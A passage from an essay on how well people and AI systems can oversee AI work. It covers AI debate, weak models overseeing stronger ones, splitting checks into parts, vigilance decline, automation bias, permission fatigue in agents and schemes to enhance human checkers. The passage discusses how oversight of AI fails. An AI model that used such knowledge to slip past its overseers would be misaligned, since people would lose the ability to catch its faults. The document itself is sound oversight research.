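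Adding AI reviewers helps less than one might expect because they resemble one another. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same passage 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of faults get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 20% do. Sumner's paired reviewers were all Claude, so the second probably added less than a different kind of reviewer would have.

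### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems should argue for opposite answers while a person decides between them. In theory, this could help a judge who can't keep the whole problem in mind. Suppose one debater claims that a program of 535,496 lines contains a fault. If it has to say which half the fault is in, then which half of that half, and so on, the dispute narrows to a single line in

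log₂ 535,496 ≈ 19 steps

The judge never needs to understand the whole program. This works only if the fault is in one place and the other debater can show when the judge is being misled.

Experiments so far have tested simpler debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Some then read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy changed little (51.3% before and 48.8% after) with a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in some cases and the wrong one in others.

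The debate helped, but its readers were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges added nothing beyond what they had gained from the debate. Across the debate and discussion groups, people were right 61% of the time, but 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A company could accept the confident judgements and pass the rest to a specialist.

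Other evidence supports this. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. We can't assume that AI judges would benefit too. Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they used weaker AI models as judges. The accuracy of one small model fell from 72% to under 48%.

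The bigger worry is that oversight may get harder as the debaters improve. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) had AI models of different strengths oversee one another in four games. When the stronger model was strong enough to win about ten out of eleven direct contests, the weaker one succeeded as overseer about 52% of the time in debate and 9% to 14% of the time in the other games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that success fell in all four games as the overseen model grew stronger. The overseers were models, so the percentages may not apply to people, but the trend probably does.

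### Dividing the work into parts

Since people can keep only about four chunks in mind, it seems sensible to give checkers small pieces. An article on CMCrossroads reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per line when they inspected more than 200 lines of code at once. In 2021 Jeffrey Wu and others at OpenAI applied the same idea to whole books. Their model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, so people could judge each step without having read the book. For about 5% of books the result matched a summary written by a person, but many of the others read like a list of unconnected events, even though each step could be acceptable on its own.

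Faults between parts are the main weakness of this approach. A program with 20 parts has

20 × 19 / 2 = 190

pairs of parts that might conflict. If 20 people check one part each, nobody is responsible for any of the pairs. Programmers limit the problem by letting parts exchange information only in a few agreed formats, which somebody can check separately.

Bun's translation shows how such a fault arises. The original program stored long filenames in blocks of 2,048 or more. The AI system left a temporary value of 64 in the new version, which cut the number of filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed. The smaller blocks also exposed a counting error elsewhere in the code, which was present in the original but had never had any effect there. Someone who compared the code containing that error with the original would have found a faithful translation.

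To catch faults like this, someone has to test the parts together, with inputs as large as those of real users. Somebody has to think of the right test, but they don't need to keep the whole program in mind.

### Attention over hours and months

All these aids depend on the checker paying attention. In 1948 Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of these in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each later half-hour. The code-review study quoted on mikeconley.ca also found that reviewers became less effective after about an hour.

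People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images for tools, much as airport staff search bags for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who check an AI system may therefore miss a larger share of its faults as it becomes more reliable. The total number missed can still fall. Among 1,000 outputs, missing 7% of 500 faults lets 35 through, while missing 30% of 10 faults lets 3 through. But one of those three may be serious, and everyone may assume the checker would have caught it.

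Automated advice can make people less accurate. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues compared people who did a simulated flying task with and without a computer that prompted them. When the computer failed to mention an event, the people using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only their instruments. Expertise only partly prevents this. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. About 80% of the radiologists' ratings were right at every level of experience when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, this fell to 20% for the least experienced and 46% for the most experienced.

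More recent work finds the same problem with language models. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw a model's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided people on the cases the model got wrong. Showing them two contrasting verdicts seemed to reduce this problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested two other ways to help people judge a model that was usually right, one of which was to make them consider the model's arguments for both answers. The paper concluded that giving useful help is hard.

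Many AI agents also strain people by asking for permission before they act. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. More requests of the same kind wouldn't have helped in these cases. In 80 of them, people had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request contained too little information, such as the name of a script but not what the script would do.

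People may not notice that they have stopped checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports interviews with 12 people who use AI, who could describe such lapses afterwards but often didn't recognise them at the time. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. They may be saving their attention for the moments that need it, which is reasonable if they can identify those moments.

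Checkers can also lose skill over months of using an AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish endoscopists (doctors who look for growths in the bowel) before and after their clinics introduced an AI aid. When the doctors worked without the aid, they found a growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The clinics didn't assign the aid at random, so something else may have changed too.

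*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between tasks, having them regularly work without AI, and planting known errors to see whether they catch them. Planted errors also allow an estimate of what slips through. If the analyst catches 12 of 20 planted errors, she finds 60%. If she also finds 30 real errors, there were probably about

30 ÷ 0.6 = 50

and she missed 20. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Planting them may also keep her more alert, since she will find something more often, but someone has to make sure that every planted error comes out again.

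### Proposals to improve the checkers themselves

Musk argues that a faster connection to the brain would help people keep AI in line with what they want. But the gain for checking AI systems looks small. An approval carries at most one bit, so sending it faster hardly matters, and the estimate for code suggests that instant reading would speed up an inspector by a factor of less than 1.4. Also, only hundreds of people had a brain-computer interface by 2026.

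Faster judgement would help more, but someone who could inspect code ten times as fast as usual would still need three to seven working weeks to check as many lines as Sumner translated in 11 days. A larger working memory might help people find faults in how parts of the code work together, but no implant has been shown to provide one, and the memory implants tested so far have mostly helped patients whose memory was poor.

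Drugs are available now, but they may improve the quality of decisions at the expense of speed. In 2017 Andreas Franke and colleagues gave 39 chess players modafinil, methylphenidate or caffeine. The players took longer over their moves and lost more games by running out of time. Modafinil and methylphenidate appeared to improve their play only when the researchers allowed for this. A person with a growing queue of AI work to check would face the same trade-off.

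Others hope to make people much more intelligent. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a halt to developing more powerful AI, and suggest that more intelligent people might then work out how to build it safely. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen reviewed possible methods in 2024 and favoured changing or selecting the genes of future children over brain implants. Those children would need about two decades to grow up.

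Estimates of the benefit of embryo selection also vary widely. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated that choosing the most promising of ten embryos could add up to about 12 IQ points. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated about 2.5 points, using the genetic predictors then available. Better predictors could raise that figure, but the children would still take years to grow up, and the company that He and colleagues studied doubled its output in ten months.
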